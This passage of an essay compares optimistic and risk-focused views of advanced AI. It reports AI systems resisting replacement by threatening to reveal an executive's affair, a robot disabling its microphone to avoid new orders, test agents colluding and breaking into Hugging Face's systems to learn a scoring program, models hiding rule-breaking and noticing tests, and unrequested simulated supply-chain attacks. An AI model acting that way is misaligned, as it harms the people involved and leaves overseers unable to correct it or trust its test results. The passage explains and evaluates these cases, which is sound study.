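2. A judge, which does the job of the old brain, approves or rejects the plan.
3. When the judge approves a plan, it also marks the intermediate steps as good. If the settlement needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, the robot will then go looking for a lubricant.

The judge is hard to design. If it understands the world as well as the planner does, it needs a motivation of its own, so the builders still have to work out how to motivate an intelligent machine. A simple program can't follow the planner's reasoning and can respond only to rough signs of what the builders want.

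Byrnes describes two ways this could go wrong, one of which researchers call outer misalignment: the judge's rule is a poor substitute for the builders' real aim. He imagines a machine that runs a company and has a judge that approves whatever raises the share price. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two while it learns enough to hack the stock exchange and stop anyone from undoing the damage.

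Alternatively, the rule may be sound but the values the machine learns may drift away from it, a problem called inner misalignment. Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example. Hawkins's book has a subsection on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he approves of it doing so. If a human neocortex can learn to override the drives evolution gave it, an artificial one might learn to override the drives its builders gave it.

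One reader of the review suggested that the judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good and bad plans, with no motives of its own. Byrnes was open to the idea but didn't know what examples would teach the network the right distinction. AI companies now do something similar when they train a network on people's ratings of answers and then use its scores to train a chatbot. This method has made chatbots far more helpful, but it has also led them to flatter users, because people tend to rate flattering answers highly.

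As a safeguard, builders could add a module that stops a robot from copying its own code. But a robot with a reason to copy itself would look for a way around the module, and would be much more intelligent than it. Hawkins considers self-replication the real danger and says that nobody should ever build a machine capable of it. He reassures readers mainly by saying that a factory able to build new factories from raw materials is more than a century away. But an AI system is a program, and a program can copy itself without a factory if it has access to enough computers.

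Builders could try leaving out the motivation and using the machine only to answer questions. Byrnes once favoured this but became less enthusiastic. He thought people would want machines that act, and companies now sell AI agents that do so. He also came to think that a machine needs rewards to learn which lines of thought are worth pursuing on a hard problem. Developers have since used rewards to train language models to reason at length. This led to large gains in mathematics and programming, which also supports his view.

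In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving machines something like people's social instincts. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently similar machines probably can too. But he says that finding code that would produce those instincts is still an unsolved problem.

His argument refutes the claim that machines modelled on the neocortex would have no goals, because nobody would find a machine without goals useful. Whether the goals would be dangerous depends on what they are and on what a very capable machine would do to achieve them.

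### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known argument that a machine could be both highly intelligent and dangerous. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have the sole final goal of calculating the digits of pi, and becoming more intelligent would make it better at that without giving it any other final goal.

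One objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that such a goal is pointless or wrong. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except for pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be unable to understand them and still be very good at achieving its goals.

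Hawkins compares intelligence to a map to make nearly the same point, that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it. This reassures him because a machine won't develop bad goals just by being intelligent, but it worries Bostrom because the machine won't develop good ones that way either.

The thesis is about which minds are possible and gives no probability that engineers will build a dangerous one. Bostrom warns that the thesis doesn't mean builders could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal they chose.

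The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

Byrnes illustrates the first two with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. If it hears the new order, it will start trying to fetch tea, and the coffee will never arrive. The robot judges its options by its present goal, so it switches off its microphone. It has no ambition or fear of death, and nobody programmed it to resist instructions. The example also weakens Hawkins's claim that a machine is unlikely to accept its first instruction and ignore later ones.

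The obvious remedy is to change the goal to "fetch coffee unless I tell you otherwise". Byrnes agrees that builders should do this, but he says nobody knows how to install such a goal precisely.

Goals with a definite end point don't necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0, and after making the paperclips it estimates the probability of a mistake at *ε*. If another check would reduce that probability to a tenth, the check is worth 0.9*ε*. The machine will therefore check again whenever

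0.9*ε* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of a check on the same scale. If checking costs nothing, the machine never has a reason to stop, and it can always use more resources to check with. If *ε* starts at 1% and each check costs a millionth, it stops after four checks. The alarming result therefore depends on resources being free and on the machine having nothing better to do with them, as Bostrom says. Builders could give the machine a reason to economise, but they would then have to specify the right costs as well as the right goal.

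Bostrom allows for other exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, and an agent with rivals of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand. His argument is strongest for a single machine far ahead of everyone else. People who expect gradual progress, with many comparable systems at any time, therefore have some reason to give the argument less weight.

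### What training teaches a machine

Bostrom's theses don't determine which goals real machines will have. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that present methods can't reliably produce the intended ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't write an AI system's goals. They adjust an enormous number of parameters until the system's behaviour scores well, and they can't read its goals from the parameters.
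2. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, so a high score doesn't show which of them the system has learned.
3. Those goals lead to different behaviour once the system can do things that were impossible in training.
4. A superhuman system with almost any of the unintended goals would have a use for resources that people need, and it would be able to take them. Its builders would have no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

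Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet food helped because sweet food was a good source of energy. For most of human history, nobody could have told from behaviour alone whether people were after calories or sweetness, because the two came together. People then invented sweeteners with no calories, and contraception, which let them have sex without passing on their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between what engineers reward and what an AI system ends up pursuing.

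Two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, had argued nearly the opposite in a 2023 essay called "AI is easy to control". Byrnes's reply quotes their estimate of a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". They argue that engineers have far more control over a neural network than anyone has over another person. Parents can reward or punish a child but can't directly adjust the connections in the child's brain, as engineers do with a network. Engineers can also put a network in the same situation thousands of times, reset its memory after each trial and see which changes to its training work best.

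This is a good answer to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could change only people's genes, and only once a generation, so it could not correct someone who developed a taste for the wrong thing. Engineers can train against the equivalent mistake in a network, but only if they notice it. Soares replied to the essay in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He accepted that having a network's parameters is a reason for hope but saw a huge gap between having them and understanding them. Researchers have since made progress in interpreting networks, though they still disagree about how to measure that progress.

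Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that Pope and Belrose's reasoning wouldn't apply to AI that learns as the brain does. He pointed out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He also argued that an AI system that keeps learning after its release is no longer quite the system its builders tested. In the comments on his post, Belrose denied that her argument depended on language models. She replied that engineers could let a system learn in many different environments during testing and see what happens.

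Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, added that someone who had observed his mind for a year wouldn't lose all understanding of him because he had read the morning paper. Byrnes replied that the relevant question was whether a person's values can change over several years. He expects companies to want general-purpose machines that learn new jobs as they go, much as a company founder has to. Belrose's method would help with such machines too, but a test that lasts weeks can miss a change in values that takes years.

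The sharpest disagreement is about machines more intelligent than their builders. Pope and Belrose argue that each controllable generation of AI can help control the next, so the process can continue "even to very high levels of capability". In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed, provided that each generation is closely aligned with the one before. He denied that the same conclusion follows if supervision merely stops each generation from causing a catastrophe. If every AI system above human level behaved well until it was given work that people can't check, each handover would seem successful until then.

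The risk of failure also grows with the number of handovers. If each one preserves alignment with probability *q*, independently of the others, then *n* of them all succeed with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*. With a 95% chance each time, all ten of ten handovers succeed about 60% of the time. Keeping the total risk over ten handovers to 1% would require each to fail only about once in a thousand times. This calculation is too pessimistic if later generations or their human supervisors can find and repair earlier mistakes. To justify an estimate as low as 1%, Pope and Belrose need to assume such repairs, very reliable handovers, or very few handovers.

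Greenblatt also thought that systems of roughly human ability would already be hard to align. He put the risk of catastrophe from their misalignment at about 15%, because companies would run huge numbers of them at high speed. Byrnes argued in a post that even an easy technical solution wouldn't be enough, since competition could lead somebody to build a dangerous system anyway.

### Merging with the machines

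Kurzweil is optimistic for a different reason. He expects humans and machines to merge, which would leave no separate species of machine to oppose people. He also argues that machine intelligence will derive from the design of the human brain, and concludes that "our civilization will remain human". He writes that people without enhancements will see the new intelligences as "transcendent servants".

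The argument from design is strongest for whole brain emulation. Bostrom agrees that an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copies, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The argument is much weaker for a machine that borrows only the brain's principles. Hawkins wants to borrow the principles of the neocortex because they would not bring human drives with them. His optimism therefore depends on machines not inheriting human drives, whereas Kurzweil's depends on their inheriting human values.

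Today's AI systems inherit from humans in another way, by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. This gives them detailed knowledge of what people value. But the same writing is full of lies, threats and struggles for power, so learning from it doesn't determine which human behaviour a system will imitate.

Merger also requires a connection to the brain good enough for a person to take part in the machine's thinking. Hawkins doubts this is close. He told Fridman that using a few signals from the brain to move an artificial arm is much easier than exchanging billions of signals with neurons whose types and functions nobody has worked out.

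Going from a few hundred signals to a few billion is a ten-million-fold increase, or about 23 doublings. That would take about 160 years at the long-run pace of progress in recording neurons, which is one doubling every seven years, and nearly 60 years at the faster recent pace. Even at one doubling a year, it would take until about 2049. A useful interface might need far fewer signals, but most of this progress has come from experiments on animals, and surgery on healthy people is likely to advance more slowly. METR's time horizon for AI systems has doubled every three to seven months.

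Even if engineers build the interface in time, merging with a machine wouldn't remove the alignment problem. Kurzweil expects non-biological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. The biological part of a merged mind would then do almost none of the thinking. If it had to approve every decision, it would slow the whole mind to human speed, and a machine without that restriction would outpace the merged mind. If it didn't, the merged mind's actions would depend on the goals of the machine part, which the builders would still have to align.

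Kurzweil could answer that the merger will be gradual, and that people with modest enhancements will be better able to supervise the next improvement. That is plausible if machines and interfaces advance together, but if machines get far ahead of the interfaces, people will have to trust the machines before they can merge with them.

Hawkins has little interest in merging anyway. He thinks a person who merged would gain little and still be mortal, and he would rather build a separate machine without the "biological nonsense". He imagines such machines carrying human knowledge into space, as a kind of offspring. He doesn't want humanity to die out, but if it did, he would take some comfort in the survival of its knowledge. This optimism is about what machines could achieve, and it gives less reassurance about the safety of the people living alongside them.

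### How trained systems have behaved

When Hawkins argued with Harris in 2021, neither had much evidence about how a capable AI system would pursue a goal. There is now a good deal of such evidence, but all of it comes from systems that people can still study and switch off.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested leading models from several companies in a fictional office. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind, and some did so in most of the trials. This closely resembles the self-preservation that Bostrom predicted. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and a model trained on human fiction may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The experiment shows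 that ordinary training doesn't rule out such behaviour, but not how common it is in normal use.

Training can also greatly reduce bad behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. For OpenAI's o3, the share of test runs with covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. Pope and Belrose can fairly cite this result, since engineers found an unwanted tendency and reduced it through training. However, the models also became more likely to mention that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

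Other developers have seen similar signs. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed much more awareness of its situation than earlier models, and wrote that it sometimes seemed to act "as though it is aware that it is a tool". This was an unmeasured impression, and it doesn't imply that the model was conscious. Situational awareness matters because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one, which makes good test results harder to interpret. Optimists need those results to be reliable because their case depends on finding and correcting mistakes.

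In the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

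Hawkins can point out that this motive had nothing to do with survival or a wish to rule. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were using the skill it called for, though on a forbidden target. But the attack did not require an "old brain". Agents with an apparently harmless interest in a scoring program found it useful to gain access to another company's computers and to work together against the rules, which is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts.

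METR's account of the agents' motive gives Yudkowsky and Soares more support. OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do within the limits of the test, but the agents pursued information about the scoring instead. This resembles the taste for sweetness, because a high score and good work usually go together in training. But the incident doesn't support their further claim that almost any such goal would lead to human extinction. People discovered and investigated the attack, and about 500 of the agents took no part in it.

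Greater capability has not reliably made systems safer. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, which placed models in a fully simulated computer network. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install. With OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on forbidden targets, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Part of the difference may be that Astra was better able to finish the attacks it started. Even so, a more skilled system with the same tendencies does more damage, so alignment training has to improve along with capability just to keep the risk from growing.

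Most AI systems still behave well most of the time, and optimists can reasonably count that as evidence for their view. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes tries to explain why it doesn't reassure him. He attributes much of people's ordinary decency to an innate drive he calls "approval reward", which makes them care what others think of them. Language models pick up some of the resulting behaviour by imitating human writing, but he expects future AI to learn differently and perhaps to lack the drive altogether. If he is wrong, and the first superhuman machines are successors of today's language models, the behaviour of present systems is much better evidence about the future than he thinks.

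## Comparing the optimistic and risk-focused accounts

People who have seen the same AI systems misbehave recommend everything from building faster to a worldwide ban. Five accounts cover most of that range, and Kurzweil's is the most hopeful. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, replied with alarm in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), the *Wired* article that made him Kurzweil's regular opponent on stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to cure most major diseases but wants his own industry to slow down. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

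| Account | Date | Speed | Machines' goals | Benefit | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human level by 2029, singularity around 2045 | Smooth, but accelerating | Human, because people merge with the machines | Far longer lives, far greater intelligence | Keep building and spend more on defences |
| Joy | About 2030 | Out of control once machines can copy themselves | Possibly at odds with ours, though human misuse worried him as much | Large, but not worth the danger | Give up the most dangerous research |
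| Amodei | Perhaps 2028 | Fast, and faster since mid-2026 | Hard to predict, but careful training can shape them | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Slow down, under inspectors and new laws |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No single date; decades for the economic effects | Slow, because organisations adopt slowly | A problem for ordinary engineering and oversight | Comparable to electricity | Make society more resilient |
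| Yudkowsky and Soares | They decline to give one | Possibly very fast | Almost certainly not the intended ones | Immense, but out of reach with present methods | Stop everywhere |

Kurzweil, Joy and Amodei give dates within about two years of one another, but each recommends something different. Narayanan and Kapoor are calm mainly because they expect adoption to be slow, whatever the date.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's answer

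Joy argued that a small group could cause a disaster with genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics because these would need little except knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He also proposed inspections to enforce the limits and an ethical oath for scientists.

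Kurzweil took the dangers seriously but thought that broad relinquishment would increase them. In 2005 he argued that it would deprive sick people of cures and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. The work would move underground, where the least responsible people would do it and nobody would develop defences. But he accepted narrow bans, for example on nanomachines able to reproduce in the wild. That October he and Joy wrote an article in *The New York Times* condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

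Kurzweil models defence on the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which the defenders have kept the damage tolerable. The comparison works poorly for superhuman AI, and he more or less conceded this when he wrote that no purely technical safeguard would hold, because a greater intelligence could get around whatever a lesser one devised. He therefore relies on people merging with machines, and on the hope that AI developed in an open society will reflect that society's values.

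Joy's precedent is weak too. The United States lost fairly little by giving up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Companies and governments expect enormous gains from AI, and they have no substitute for it.

### Amodei's two sides

Amodei has personal reasons to want medical progress, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate. He guessed that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. Like Hawkins, he thought that experiments would be too slow to allow anything faster.

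Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the dangers. Semafor reports that he thought AI could be better than people at "essentially everything" in two years, and that he feared AI seizing power, autocracies using it for repression and individuals building biological weapons. He also criticised the most pessimistic writers for language that was often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but he thought the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

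By September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The public evidence for that is mixed, since Epoch's capability index has risen steadily and Anthropic itself found no sustained twofold acceleration. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

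He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

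He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argued that "an extra year or two" of research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to go with these steps. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a dangerous model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

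In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and he thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Even the longer total assumes that each wait delays the next model by its full length, but developers could do much of the other work on that model in the meantime.

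In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of the proposed rules but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic speeds up its rivals by competing at the frontier, whatever example it sets. Amodei says a leading company has more influence over safety practices but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

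Governments have been less receptive than rival companies. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting those products adopted. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes in medicine or transport can do serious harm. Factories needed about forty years to benefit much from electric power, since they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In a more recent example, the developer of a program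 for detecting sepsis in hospital patients reported good accuracy, but an independent study found that the program missed two-thirds of cases.

Optimists expect people's caution about relying on AI to limit the danger. They argue that a machine that misread its instructions catastrophically would probably fail at small jobs first, so nobody would trust it with large ones. For the remaining risks, they recommend methods from other industries, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power and a single leak could defeat the restriction. They would rather strengthen possible targets of attack, for example by improving cyber defences.

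The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this account because OpenAI was still testing the agents, so cautious customers could not have prevented it by refusing to adopt them. AI companies are also the first and least hesitant users of their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that keeping test systems properly isolated is an ordinary precaution of the kind they recommend. Their economic forecast could also be right even if Amodei's fears are justified, because AI could transform research in a few laboratories while most workplaces change slowly.

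### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares reject both pacing and ordinary oversight because they think humanity would not survive its first failure with a superhuman system. They want an international treaty that bans more advanced AI, the large computing centres needed to train it, and research into more efficient algorithms. They suggest a possible threshold under which nobody could own more computing power than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would accept military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort.

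The treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that its proponents seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has learned how to do so safely.

Some politicians want a ban too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. A treaty that included those states would answer his first objection if inspectors could verify it. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which helps inspectors, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed.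 Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban research on algorithms as well, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

### What happened when the two sides talked

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the probability of catastrophe, and well-informed people's estimates of that probability differ more than a hundredfold. The best direct study of this disagreement is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all specialists in AI or existential risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read background material, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

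At the end of the study, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed journal version of the study, refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

Timelines explained little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at most economically valuable mental work. The sceptics expected its effects to unfold more slowly and thought people would have time to respond. The groups also disagreed about the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes gradually, while the concerned group thought this was a poor guide when a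 new kind of intelligence was involved.

Events before 2030 were unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to reduce the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point.

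The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which shows that many of the sceptics doubted that a disaster would happen soon more than they doubted that it could happen at all. But the question was also much broader than the one about 2100, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement.

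The Forecasting Research Institute had seen a similar split in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. That figure covers all causes, though people sometimes quote it as an estimate of AI risk. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

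The forecasts that can now be checked do not clearly show whom to trust. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how much existential risk they predicted.

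Larger surveys suggest that most researchers don't belong to either camp. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to look them up.

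### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, each year of waiting would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. Waiting would still save more of them than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points a year. People who want to hurry and people who want to wait can therefore both claim to be saving lives, and which group is right depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk.

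Bostrom made his name by warning about superintelligence, but his 2026 paper mostly supports building it fairly soon. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

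(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also considers waiting. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, *P*, at a proportional rate *k*. His assumptions imply that waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

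*kP* > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side is roughly the share of people who die each year and whom a successful launch would have saved. Solving for *P* gives the risk at which to launch:

*P*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

With *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year (*k* ≈ 0.105), *P*\* is about 19%. The best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, people would launch with about a 19% chance of killing everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the same waits in its tables.

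The short wait depends heavily on the other assumptions. In the table below, the risk always starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The first two rows match Bostrom's published figures, and the others follow from the same reasoning with different inputs.

| Assumptions | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 19% | 8 months |
| People value each later year 3% less | 15% | 2.6 years |
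| Success adds only 20 years of life | 6% | 11 years |
| People die at the actual present rate | 6% | 11 years |
| Future generations count, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year | 0.9% | 29 years |

The actual death rate matters because the basic model spreads deaths evenly over time. If people have an average of 40 years left, the model implies that 2.5% of them, or more than 200 million, die in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, since most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. The wait would be slightly less than 11 years in practice, because the death rate of people now living will rise as they age.

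Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. In the basic model, if the risk fell by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that launching at once would be best. If the risk fell by half each year, the best wait would be 2.6 years, by which time the risk would be about 3%.

Including future generations changes the answer most. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom took this view in 2003, when he argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could last for billions of years and 1% of a billion is ten million. In his 2026 paper, he deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive and says that a full answer would need more.

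Even people who give no weight to future generations for their own sake may want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. The paper suggests that young people's wish to save their parents roughly balances old people's wish to protect their grandchildren, but this leaves out the wish for humanity to continue. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, although an AI controlled by a tyrant could make life worse than death for many people.

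People alive today also have differing interests. In the basic model, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of up to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait about four years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. But people don't necessarily follow their narrow interests; Häggström, for example, is 58 and calls the case for haste abhorrent.

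In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study. On that assumption, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and pause before releasing the system. For example, if the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is about 16 months. Amodei also argues that a pause is most useful when researchers have capable systems to study. Both plans need a laboratory that can contain the system during study, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

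Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move the work into secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be sudden once it ended. His model gives the best length for a pause that works as planned, so it can't show whether a real government should attempt one.

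### Motives and evidence

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful and to obtain rules that burden smaller rivals. Others accuse the same companies of playing it down so that they can keep building. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently didn't think slowing down would cost the company much.

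Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz finds that this is only sometimes true. The better answer is that a company's motives don't determine whether its warnings are correct, though they are a reason to check its claims, as outside evaluators with employee-like access would do. Money can't explain the whole disagreement, since the sceptical superforecasters had no AI company to protect. Writers who warn of catastrophe also have something to gain, including book sales, donations and influence.

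The charge of wishful thinking is hardest to dismiss when someone's plans depend on the conclusion. Kurzweil hopes to live long enough for AI to extend his life indefinitely. Amodei holds that careful work can make AI safe, and Mowshowitz says he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. But people also start and join companies because of what they already believe, so a belief that suits someone's career didn't necessarily come from it.

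Optimists in turn accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making a prediction that nothing could refute, since they can treat an AI system's misbehaviour as confirmation and its good behaviour as a sign that it isn't yet capable enough to be dangerous. This is a fair criticism of their near-certainty. Their defenders can reply that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted behaviour like the Hugging Face agents' pursuit of the scoring program, but many people who expect no catastrophe also expected it.

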